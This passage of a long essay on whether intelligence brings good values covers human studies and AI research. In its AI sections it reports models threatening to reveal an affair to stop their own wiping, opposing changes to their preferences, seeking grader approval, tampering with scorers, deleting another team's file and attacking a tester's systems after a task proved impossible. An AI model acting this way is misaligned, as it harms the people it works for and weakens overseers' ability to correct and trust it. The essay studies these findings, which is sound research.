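An aim that fails one of these tests may still have been a final goal. For example, religious converts sometimes stop valuing something they once valued for its own sake, perhaps after learning new facts. The tests show how an aim responds to information, reflection and self-control. The hope that a more intelligent agent would give up a bad aim depends on that response.

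### Sorting the four pursuits

| Pursuit | Most likely explanation | Best candidate for a final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A means to comfort, security or status | A miser who hoards in secret and never spends |
| Sex | Close to a basic drive | Ordinary sexual desire |
| Religious obedience | Depends partly on beliefs about God | A believer who would obey without expecting any good to result |
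| Conquest | A means to gain, security or glory, often in a collective trap | Glory, with conquest as a means to it |

Most people would lose interest in money if it stopped buying things or impressing anyone. The secret miser is an exception, and Robinson and Berridge's work suggests how someone could become one. They report that things associated with a reward can become attractive in themselves. Rats, for example, approach a lever that merely signals food. Money is associated with almost everything people can buy, so it could become attractive in the same way, though this is only a guess. Rats also find a signal more attractive if food follows it half the time than if food always follows, so a compulsive gambler may crave the uncertainty more than the winnings.

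Sex is much more plausibly a final goal, since people often want it for no further reason. But a politician who wrecks his marriage by having an affair does not want to wreck it, and would much rather nobody found out. His goal is ordinary, and the harm comes from weakness of will or caring too little about his family.

Religious obedience is the hardest to classify. A believer who refuses treatment for a sick child may think that prayer will heal the child, or that God forbids the treatment and knows best. If the believer became convinced that God wanted the child to see a doctor, they would probably take the child to one. The refusal is then a means rather than a final goal, and a mistaken one if the belief is false. Obedience itself could still be a final goal. In Genesis, God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac without giving a reason, and Abraham prepares to do it.

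Whether such obedience is foolish depends on whether God exists and what God commands, and intelligent people disagree about both. For most believers, obedience mainly involves things like prayer and charity. An atheist who lists religion among humanity's pointless goals assumes an answer that many readers will reject. Refusing a child effective treatment is a better example because the harm is clear, but it is also the example that most plainly depends on a particular belief.

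Conquerors usually have several motives. In Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta, Athenian envoys say that fear, honour and self-interest led their city to build and keep its empire. When the motive is self-interest, conquest is a means to other gains. Fear often leads to a collective trap, in which each side acts to protect itself and all end up worse off. Honour, or glory, is more likely to be a final goal.

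Frederick the Great of Prussia, a talented writer, musician and general, is a good example. In 1740 he published a book attacking Machiavelli, in which he condemned rulers who start wars out of ambition. That December, he invaded the Austrian province of Silesia. He admitted in a letter to a friend that he had been tempted by a desire for glory and the satisfaction of seeing his name in the newspapers and later in history books. He had just published the arguments against such a war, and he planned the invasion for weeks, so ignorance and momentary weakness don't explain the invasion well. But Silesia was rich, so he had more than one motive. He also might have chosen to win the same fame without fighting if he could have.

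Sexual desire and the love of glory are therefore the strongest candidates for final goals, and neither is harmful in itself. The four pursuits provide little evidence that intelligent people want to do harm for its own sake, but much better evidence that they can pursue ordinary goals with too little concern for the people they harm, as Ishii did with his prisoners. This is enough to support the claim that an intelligent agent can lack good values.

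### The objection that people do not have final goals

This sorting assumes that people have final goals. The Gradient essay *After Orthogonality* (February 2026) argues that rational people don't have them, and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. In its view, people instead take part in practices such as mathematics, friendship and art. A practice here is a network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions, in which acting well usually makes it easier to act well in future.

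The essay's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. A mathematician who finds an elegant proof has done something worthwhile and has also helped others find more proofs. The essay argues that it is artificial to ask which of these is the real goal and which is the means. Similarly, honest talk between friends deepens their friendship and is also part of it.

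The essay summarises this way of acting as "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about kindness tries to make the world kinder, but only by kind means. The proposed rule for choosing an action is roughly:

value of an action = *f*(how kind it is) + *g*(how much kindness the agent can expect to show later)

Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower. Suppose that *f* runs from 0 to 10 and *g* from 0 to 3. The agent might accept a slightly less kind action, scoring 9 instead of 10 on *f*, if this greatly increased its future kindness. But it would never choose an action scoring 2 over one scoring 10, because future kindness could add at most 3. An agent that maximised total kindness, by contrast, might do something terrible now to be kinder later.

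The essay concedes that anyone can redescribe a practice as the pursuit of a goal by making the goal complicated enough, but considers such descriptions unnatural. It also concedes that agents that simply maximise a goal may be a natural kind of agent too.

The account is persuasive for mathematics and friendship but fits money, sex, obedience and conquest less well. A financier who defrauds pensioners wants the money and doesn't much care how he gets it; he isn't trying to practise finance excellently. He separates means from ends in the way the essay describes as unnatural in a practice. A defender could answer that he is not fully rational, but the argument from human aims requires only that people like him be good at planning.

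A life of prayer fits the idea of a practice better, since praying well may make a person better at prayer. So does soldiering in a warrior culture, where each victory provides the wealth and experience for the next war. The Gradient acknowledges that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also spread themselves. If so, the argument about people still holds with different wording: intelligent people can devote themselves to harmful practices, even if they have no final goals.

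Armstrong assumed that his charity worker's dedication could serve making paperclips as well as saving lives. If that dedication consists of habits and standards that make sense only in caring for people, there may be no separate goal to replace, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about machines from people. Someone could still build a machine that maximises a goal, but its behaviour would be hard to predict from that of people, who are a different kind of agent.

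A machine that followed a practice would not necessarily be safe either. The Gradient's *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue* discusses whether an AI mathematician would still be doing mathematics if it took over the Earth's resources to get more computing power. The essay argues that mathematics probably has natural boundaries that exclude this, but accepts that they are hard to define. An AI marriage therapist on Mars might also serve one couple well while doing great harm to everyone else. The essay proposes training machines in virtues that apply to everything they do, such as kindness and honesty. A reader objects in a comment that this imposes human standards on machines from outside, although the essay warns against imposing outside standards on a practice.

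A less demanding idea of a goal may be enough for judging danger. Dung suggests that saying a system has a goal means describing a pattern in its behaviour. In this sense, both the financier and the mathematician have goals, whatever happens inside them. A machine that kept finding new ways to acquire computers and avoid being switched off would also have one, and people would have the same reason to stop it whether it was maximising a goal or following a practice.

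## What studies of people say about intelligence and harmful conduct

Researchers compare large groups to learn whether intelligence tends to improve people's values, because single cases such as Ishii's cannot show a tendency. They have studied how intelligence test scores relate to crime, cooperation, compassion, religious belief and drug use.

Most of these studies record what people do, not what they want. Suppose two men both want an expensive car, and neither cares much about other people. One steals a car. The other trains as an accountant and buys one, because he can see that earning a salary is a safer way to get it. If the accountant is more intelligent, a study that compares their criminal records will link intelligence to better conduct, even though both men have the same goal.

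### Violent crime

The clearest link is with violent crime. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* examined men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975, including 119,195 pairs of full brothers. By 2009, 6.6% of these brothers had at least one conviction for violence. On a nine-point scale of cognitive ability, the men with convictions averaged 3.9 and the others 5.2, a gap of 0.72 standard deviations. That gap is large, but if scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the violent offenders scored higher than the average man without such a conviction.

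Family circumstances may explain part of the gap. Half-brothers were twice as likely as full brothers to have a conviction, and had lower average scores. A troubled childhood could both lower a boy's test scores and make him more violent.

Clever offenders may also be better at avoiding arrest. However, *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* cites an earlier review that found the link between lower intelligence and offending in people's own reports of their offences as well as in official records. Delinquents scored about half a standard deviation lower than other people. Avoiding arrest therefore probably doesn't explain the whole link, unless clever offenders also hide more from researchers.

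Even if more intelligent people really are less violent, their goals may be no different. An intelligent person can often get money and respect legally, and has more to lose by going to prison. *The Association Between Academic Achievement and Subsequent Youth Offending*, which pools many studies, finds a weak link between poor school results and later offending. The link persisted after researchers allowed for earlier offending and other differences between pupils. This fits the idea that people offend less when they have better prospects, although impatience could also cause both bad marks and crime.

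Convictions for violence also leave out most of the harmful conduct cited in the argument from human aims. A general who invades a neighbouring country for glory is unlikely to be convicted. The financier's fraud is not a violent crime, and it takes some intelligence to carry out. The Swedish figures therefore cannot show whether clever people do less harm overall.

### Cooperation in repeated games

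Experiments can come closer to separating goals from means, because everyone faces the same choices and rewards. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave students a reasoning test and divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them why. Pairs within each group then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This game resembles the two rulers' decision about whether to build armies, except that the same two players may face the choice several times.

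In each round, both players earned 48 points if they cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. A player who defected immediately would gain 2 extra points in the first round, but if the partner then defected for the rest of the game, that player could expect a total of only 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

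The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. As they played more games with new partners, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the other. We would expect this pattern if both groups had similar goals and differed only in how well they learned and carried out a profitable strategy.

Two other results support this interpretation. Proto and colleagues asked the players whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, and found no significant difference between the groups. They also ran games with only a 50% chance of another round, which made cooperation less profitable. Both groups then cooperated at similarly low rates, apart from one unusual session. Proto and colleagues conclude that the more intelligent players "are not unconditional cooperators".

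The lower-scoring players more often defected right after a round in which both partners had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to a known lapse in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. In other games, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the two groups kept to their agreements about equally well.

The same researchers then tested 214 people in Heidelberg for *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022). Intelligence again did not predict whether someone cooperated in the first round. Lower-scoring players cooperated more in mixed groups than among themselves, apparently because they learned from the higher-scoring players. But the higher-scoring players became harsher in mixed groups and were less likely to resume cooperating after a partner defected.

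In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players put less trust in less able partners. In another game, where the players preferred different ways of coordinating, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred when the two players' payoffs were fairly equal, but gave way when the payoffs were more unequal.

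These results raise doubts about Railton's hope that superintelligent machines would value humans as partners, because people in these experiments cooperated when it benefited them, with partners of roughly similar ability.

### Compassion and cruelty

Personality questionnaires come closer to measuring what people care about. The psychologist Stewart-Williams describes two reviews of how personality relates to intelligence. One, published in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers more than 162,000 people, and the other, by Stanek and Ones, covers more than two million from over fifty nations.

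The relevant trait is agreeableness, which includes being kind, trusting and cooperative. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) reports a correlation of −0.01 between agreeableness and general mental ability, based on 329,621 people. The review in *Psychological Bulletin* found a correlation of 0.00 for agreeableness and only 0.02 for honesty-humility. One part of honesty-humility, a lack of interest in wealth and status, had a correlation of 0.06 with intelligence. Intelligent people therefore seem almost as likely as anyone else to share the financier's love of money.

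The evidence that compassion is an exception comes almost entirely from one study, Project Talent, a survey of American high school students that began in 1960. Stanek and Ones report a correlation of 0.26 between compassion and general mental ability, based on 357,568 people, more than 99% of them from Project Talent. When they exclude that study, in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the correlation falls to −0.01, although only 3,021 people remain.

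The survey is too large for chance to explain a correlation of 0.26, but the wording of its questions might. Some teenagers may also have been better at recognising which answers would make them look good. Other evidence gives little support for a correlation that high. In nearly 42,000 people, the correlation between compassion and fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was −0.07.

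Tolerance correlates at 0.22 with general mental ability but at −0.10 with fluid ability, so tolerant opinions may depend more on what people have learned than on how well they reason. The first correlation might encourage someone who shares Aaronson's view that learning widens people's sympathies.

The "dark triad" consists of psychopathy (callousness and impulsive behaviour), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and narcissism (a sense of superiority). *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposite hypotheses about how these traits relate to intelligence. According to the "evil genius" hypothesis, intelligent people are more likely to have the traits because they can exploit others successfully. According to the "compensatory" hypothesis, less intelligent people manipulate others because they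 cannot succeed in more respectable ways. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the correlations between intelligence and the three traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, which supports neither hypothesis.

O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, who might have very high levels of psychopathy. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, included offenders and still found a correlation of only −0.08 between intelligence and psychopathy among 34,253 people. This weak link came from the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy, while superficial charm and manipulativeness had no link with intelligence. Intelligent people may therefore be slightly better at controlling themselves but no less willing to use others.

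Two results point to a stronger link. Michels merged the original data on 966 people from seven studies and found a correlation of −0.32 between intelligence and psychopathy, although most of the separate studies had correlations of about −0.1. Michels suggests that each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full link. But merging different groups can also exaggerate a correlation, for example if one study tested prisoners with low intelligence scores and another tested less psychopathic people with higher scores. In its own sample of 701 people, the research organisation Clearer Thinking found correlations with intelligence of −0.24 for sadism and −0.20 for narcissism, but only −0.02 for Machiavellianism.

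Some evidence also points in the opposite direction. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites Stanek and Ones for a link between Machiavellianism and fluid intelligence. Stanek and Ones report a correlation of 0.20, but it comes from only three samples with 1,070 people in total. In a group of 71,738 people, those with higher fluid intelligence were slightly less manipulative.

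### Whether studying ethics helps

A defender of Aaronson's view might say that intelligence improves people only if they use it to think about right and wrong. Ethics professors do this for a living. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, eating meat, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, and keeping in touch with one's mother.

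The ethicists expressed somewhat stricter moral views. But according to Schwitzgebel's summary, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. Their behaviour was also not consistently closer to their own views than other professors' was. It was closer on voting but further away on charitable donations.

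The researchers also sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students. The bioethics news site BioEdge reports that ethicists answered 62% of them and professors outside philosophy answered 58%, which is not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of student emails replied to about 64% of the ones the researchers sent. People's descriptions of their own conduct can be far from the truth, which is also a reason to be cautious about personality questionnaires.

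Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see the results as challenging the idea that intellectual reasoning has much power over people's moral lives. The evidence is limited, because answering emails and voting are minor matters and all the professors were highly educated. Some ethicists might also have behaved worse if they had chosen another subject. Even so, the findings suggest that it is common for people to learn a great deal about ethics without behaving noticeably better, and that Dung's amoralist professor is an extreme case of this.

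### Religious belief and drug use

More intelligent people are slightly less religious on average. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* found this small link in almost every case it examined, and it was strongest for what people say they believe. *Do Religiosity and Spirituality Differ in Their Relationship with Crystallized Intelligence?* gives some possible reasons. More intelligent people tend to rely more on analysis than on intuition, which may make them less religious. They may also find other ways to meet some of the needs that religion meets.

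None of this shows that religious belief is mistaken. False opinions can become fashionable among educated people, and many brilliant people have been devout. *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings* also acknowledges that the evidence comes mainly from Western, Christian countries, especially the United States. The link might be different in Hindu or Buddhist societies.

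A survey about belief in God also provides little evidence about harmful obedience. If intelligence does make people less likely to obey a preacher who forbids medical treatment, it may do so by changing their beliefs rather than their final goals.

Studies of drug use suggest that more intelligent people don't always behave more prudently. In a Dutch study called TRAILS, more intelligent young adolescents were more likely to use alcohol and cannabis as young adults, according to *How Competent are Adolescent Bullying Perpetrators and Victims in Mastering Normative Developmental Tasks in Early Adulthood?*. A second Dutch study found the same for alcohol. James White and David Batty reported a similar pattern for illegal drugs among people born in Britain in 1970.

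The Dutch researchers suggest that intelligent people are more likely to go to university, where drinking and smoking cannabis are common, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, the students' goals may be much like those of other people their age. Trying cannabis is also different from being addicted to it, so these results do not show that intelligent people are more likely to ruin their lives with drugs.

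### How many exceptions a real tendency allows

Suppose that intelligence and benevolence have a correlation of 0.2. That is generous given the near-zero correlations between intelligence and agreeableness, but it is similar in size to the link between intelligence and violent crime. The gap between the Swedish brothers is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.18 between intelligence and having a conviction.

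People three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would then average 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in benevolence. Their benevolence would still vary, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.2²) = 0.98. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 27% of them would be less benevolent than the average person.

The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The last column shows the share of people who would be more than two standard deviations below average in benevolence, and so perhaps dangerously callous.

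| Correlation | Average benevolence of very intelligent people | Below average | Far below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 38% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 27% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4% | 0.003% |

About one person in 740, or roughly 11 million people worldwide, is at least three standard deviations above average in intelligence. If the correlation between intelligence and benevolence were 0.2, more than two million of them would be less benevolent than average.

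The table also gives some grounds for optimism. Even a correlation of 0.2 cuts the share of very callous people among the highly intelligent from 2.3% to 0.4%. Among a thousand highly intelligent people chosen for powerful jobs, that would mean about 4 very callous people instead of 23, which is an important difference.

### Humans and other animals

The amount of harm an animal does depends on its abilities as well as its aims, so the fact that humans have caused far more destruction than any other species does not show that intelligence makes aims worse. In the 1970s, male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania used their hands and teeth to attack a neighbouring group repeatedly until they had killed its adult males. Human armies with much the same aim have killed millions of people because they had guns, ships and railways.

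To compare the aims of the two species fairly, we would need to know what chimpanzees would do with human abilities. Nobody knows, but there is little reason to think they would be gentler than humans. Humans have also used their abilities to do good that no chimpanzee could match, such as eradicating smallpox. Jane Goodall, who studied the Gombe chimpanzees, spent decades campaigning to protect them. Her intelligence does not explain why she chose that cause, since mathematicians are highly intelligent too and few of them become conservationists.

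The comparison between chimpanzees and people is better evidence that ability makes existing aims more dangerous. A chimpanzee that does not care about frogs is no threat to them as a species, but people who care just as little can drain a wetland to build houses. A machine's indifference to people could likewise become more dangerous as its abilities grew, even if its goals stayed the same.

### Extending the trend to superintelligence

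In an online discussion of whether the orthogonality thesis holds among humans, one participant complained that people worried about AI had ignored research linking higher IQ to less crime and violence. Another replied that the link exists but is not worth much attention. Even if more intelligent people do behave slightly better, expecting a superintelligence to behave much better assumes that the link extends from ordinary people to superintelligence, and from avoiding crime to human values in general.

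The second participant offered an analogy with rockets. Large rockets such as the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, tend to explode less often than the small ones that start-ups build, and small military rockets explode all the time. But nobody should hurriedly build a rocket a hundred times larger than the Saturn V and trust its size to make it safe.

The first participant answered that the explanation for the rockets is obvious. An explosion costs more when the rocket is larger, so engineers spend more on testing. Nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly than others, so this cannot be why clever people commit fewer crimes. The participant argued that if intelligence and goals are unrelated in machines, someone should explain why they seem to be related in humans.

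Human studies suggest several reasons why clever people may do less harm that do not require intelligence to improve their goals. Clever people can earn money without stealing it. They are better at seeing that a small gain now may lead to a larger loss later, and they make fewer mistakes when carrying out a plan. In a society with police, wages and partners of similar ability, all of this encourages good behaviour. A superintelligence might also plan carefully and make few mistakes, but it would not necessarily face the same incentives.

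Other participants' explanations do involve what people want. One suggested that nearly everyone is kind to at least some people, so unkindness usually comes from false beliefs or poor self-control, which intelligence helps correct. Another suggested that intelligent people are less prone to blind faith and tribal loyalty, which vary from group to group, and so act more on basic desires that all humans share. If either is right, greater intelligence could improve people's conduct considerably. But, as Yudkowsky objected to Aaronson, a machine might lack the feelings that most people share.

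Predicting a machine's benevolence from the correlation among people depends almost entirely on assuming that the trend continues far outside the human range, in a different kind of mind. Suppose a machine is 50 standard deviations above the average human in intelligence. If the correlation of 0.2 applied to it, we would expect it to be 10 standard deviations above average in benevolence, and so kinder than anyone who has ever lived. Even with a correlation of 0.1, we would expect it to be 5 standard deviations above average, which is still exceptionally kind.

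Studies of gifted people provide little evidence that intelligence implies good values. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* reports that earlier research had reliably linked giftedness to only two of the five main personality traits, and agreeableness was not one of them. Gifted people were more open to new ideas and less prone to anxiety and other negative emotions.

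## What AI systems show about capability and values

Researchers can copy a language model, train each copy differently, and compare the results. A similar experiment on people would require raising the same child twice, once to be kind and once to be cruel, which is impossible. Researchers can also ask a model the same question thousands of times, far more than a human volunteer would tolerate. This work tests machines directly, so the human comparison is now useful only where it adds to what the experiments show.

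Language models may not have goals stable enough for the argument from human aims to apply to them, since a small change in the wording of a prompt can reverse a model's answer.

### Whether language models have stable goals

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer with a single letter. The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

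They then looked for a set of scores, one for each outcome, that would predict a model's choices. Because the choices varied, they treated each score as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If the parrot's mean score is 1, another outcome's is 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

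The scores were better at predicting the choices of more capable models, whose choices were also more consistent. Random answers would produce a cycle, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

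The preferences of different models also became more alike as capability rose. This resembles the convergence that Armstrong argued against, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data caused it. The models were not converging on anything obviously good, either. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which is encouraging, but they were also more opposed to having their preferences changed.

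Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is too easy to find scores that fit a fixed list of choices. If a model really prefers one outcome to another, it should also prefer an improved version of the first. They took 100 outcomes, many of them from the same list, and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. The versions of a recession, for example, could run from a deep slump to a mild slowdown. They had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any worse one.

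On average, models passed 59.5% of the comparisons. The table shows the pass rates of models tested both with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest of three) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest of three) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
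| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped in most cases, but larger models were not consistently better, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized model. Ajayi and colleagues warn that the effect of size is hard to interpret, because developers often train small models to imitate large ones.

The test is demanding, because one small reversal in the six steps between the seven versions is enough to fail. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 92% of the time would pass only about 60% of comparisons, which is close to the average. The test is also lenient, because a model that treats all seven versions alike passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices clearly followed the quality of the outcome in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest share of any model. That may be reasonable, since someone could prefer ending a famine to every version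 of a pay rise.

Ajayi and colleagues also report that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the training texts contain conflicting views on these subjects. However, they had only one set of versions about religion and three about personal freedom.

The two studies are compatible. Models' choices have a clear direction, but their finer rankings are unreliable, which is probably true of people too. The argument from human aims depends only on the clear direction. A man who always prefers wealth to poverty wants money, even if he can't decide consistently between a bonus and a longer holiday. A bigger limitation is that both studies record questionnaire answers, which can be far from conduct, as they were for the ethics professors who overstated how many emails they answered.

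### Whether values can change while ability stays the same

If a model's values came automatically with its intelligence, developers could not change them without making it more or less intelligent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructions, extra reasoning or a small amount of further training could shift a model's answers about values without reducing its general abilities. This supports the orthogonality thesis on a small scale. But many people hold the values studied, such as tradition and achievement, so the result does not extend to a goal like making paperclips.

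Changing one value on its own may be harder. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can produce broadly harmful behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A chatbot trained to give bad advice about one subject might start to give harmful answers about others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is uneven, and that the network's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions the model will answer badly. They also found that fine-tuning changed this activity in similar ways for the training examples and the test questions.

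Aaronson expected models to learn facts and values "as part of the same package". Emergent misalignment suggests that a model's values do come as a package, since changing one can change the others. It also makes Armstrong's imaginary charity worker less plausible, because replacing "saving lives" with another goal might alter much else. But these changes can be for the worse, and the model's knowledge of ethics does not prevent them.

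The spread can also improve a model's behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Anthropic researchers to correct a fault in the company's models. In one test, an AI agent reading a company's emails learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee called off the wipe. Other tests gave the agent a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

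The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar situations in which an AI had behaved well. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful reasoning about why the AI should behave well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

A very different set of examples did as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model was never in a dilemma itself and only had to talk, but it behaved better when it later had to act, and it also did better in a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19%.

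This differs from the case of the ethics professors, whose studies did not seem to improve their conduct. Training adjusts the same weights that produce a model's actions, so learning to give good advice can change what the model does. A machine version of the amoralist professor is still possible, but this kind of training did not appear to produce one in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cover a limited number of situations and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

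### What reinforcement learning adds

A model trained with reinforcement learning could learn to do what its developers want, or it could learn to get high scores from the grader (the person or program that scores its behavior). The model behaves the same way in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, made two copies of a model and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of computer code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then asked both copies to write code and measured how often each used the first style:

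grader gap = (rate when the grader likes the style) − (rate when the grader dislikes it)

As an invented example, if the first copy used the style in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that acted only on users' preferences would have a negative gap, because those preferences are always the opposite of the grader's.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. In pairings without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero, so the models had not just become more obedient in general. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. Its beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept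 the promise much more in a late version than in an early one.

The method also worked on models whose habits the researchers already knew. After a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b learned to exploit flaws in scoring, its gap on one coding style rose from 33 points to 86.

This experiment is the best experimental support so far for the view that training can produce a goal nobody intended. Unlike the evolution analogy, it compares the same system at several stages and measures the change. But the setting was artificial. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the experiment does not show that models on sale behave this way.

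It also does not show that the grader's approval is a final goal. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect something else, for instance by avoiding further changes to itself. The financier is hard to classify for the same reason, but researchers could run the tests on a model. If a model sought high scores only to prevent retraining, it should stop seeking them once it was convinced that no retraining would follow.

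### Whether more capable models behave better

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

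OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies also make some of the most capable models, so the results might seem to support Aaronson's view that intelligence and good conduct tend to go together.

But the companies also differ in the data they use, the behaviour they reward and the effort they put into safety. Suppose a careful company has two strong models, and the stronger one cheats in 4% of runs and the other in 2%. A careless company has two weaker models, and the stronger one cheats in 60% of runs and the other in 50%. Across all four models, the careful company's strong models cheat far less than the careless company's weak ones, even though the more capable model at each company cheats more.

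Comparing models from one company removes some of these differences. Gray Swan reports a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, far below that of Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google may have improved its training between the two releases as well as making the model more capable. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs.

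The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked more directly at whether cheating varies with capability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system, within set rules. Every model cheated some of the time, and AISI found no clear trend with capability. It concludes that training methods largely determine how much a model cheats. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs each, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

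Even a clear trend would be as hard to interpret as the link between intelligence and crime, because a model that can solve a problem honestly has less reason to cheat. Researchers can rule out this explanation by setting tasks that have no honest solution. AISI did so once by accident, when a faulty setup made a task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to attack AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. One case doesn't show how most models would behave, but deliberately impossible tasks would test values better than tasks a strong model can complete.

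Models may also score well because they detect that they are being tested. A model like the late version of o3 could behave honestly whenever it predicted that the grader would reward honesty. Asking models about their conduct does not solve the problem, since AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Greater capability does not reliably help models understand what people care about, either. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine models examples of a user's choices in which a moral value always appeared with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoided harm and used formal language over one that was fair and used informal language. The researchers then swapped the styles and asked the models which assistant the user would choose. The models picked the one with the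 moral value the user had chosen before only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and larger models did slightly worse.

The examples fitted both explanations equally well, so choosing the formal assistant was not a logical mistake. The test also measured predictions about someone else, not the models' own values. Still, it shows how an assistant could generalise wrongly from accurate information about what a person likes. The problem showed no sign of lessening in the larger models.

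### Steady aims and erratic mistakes

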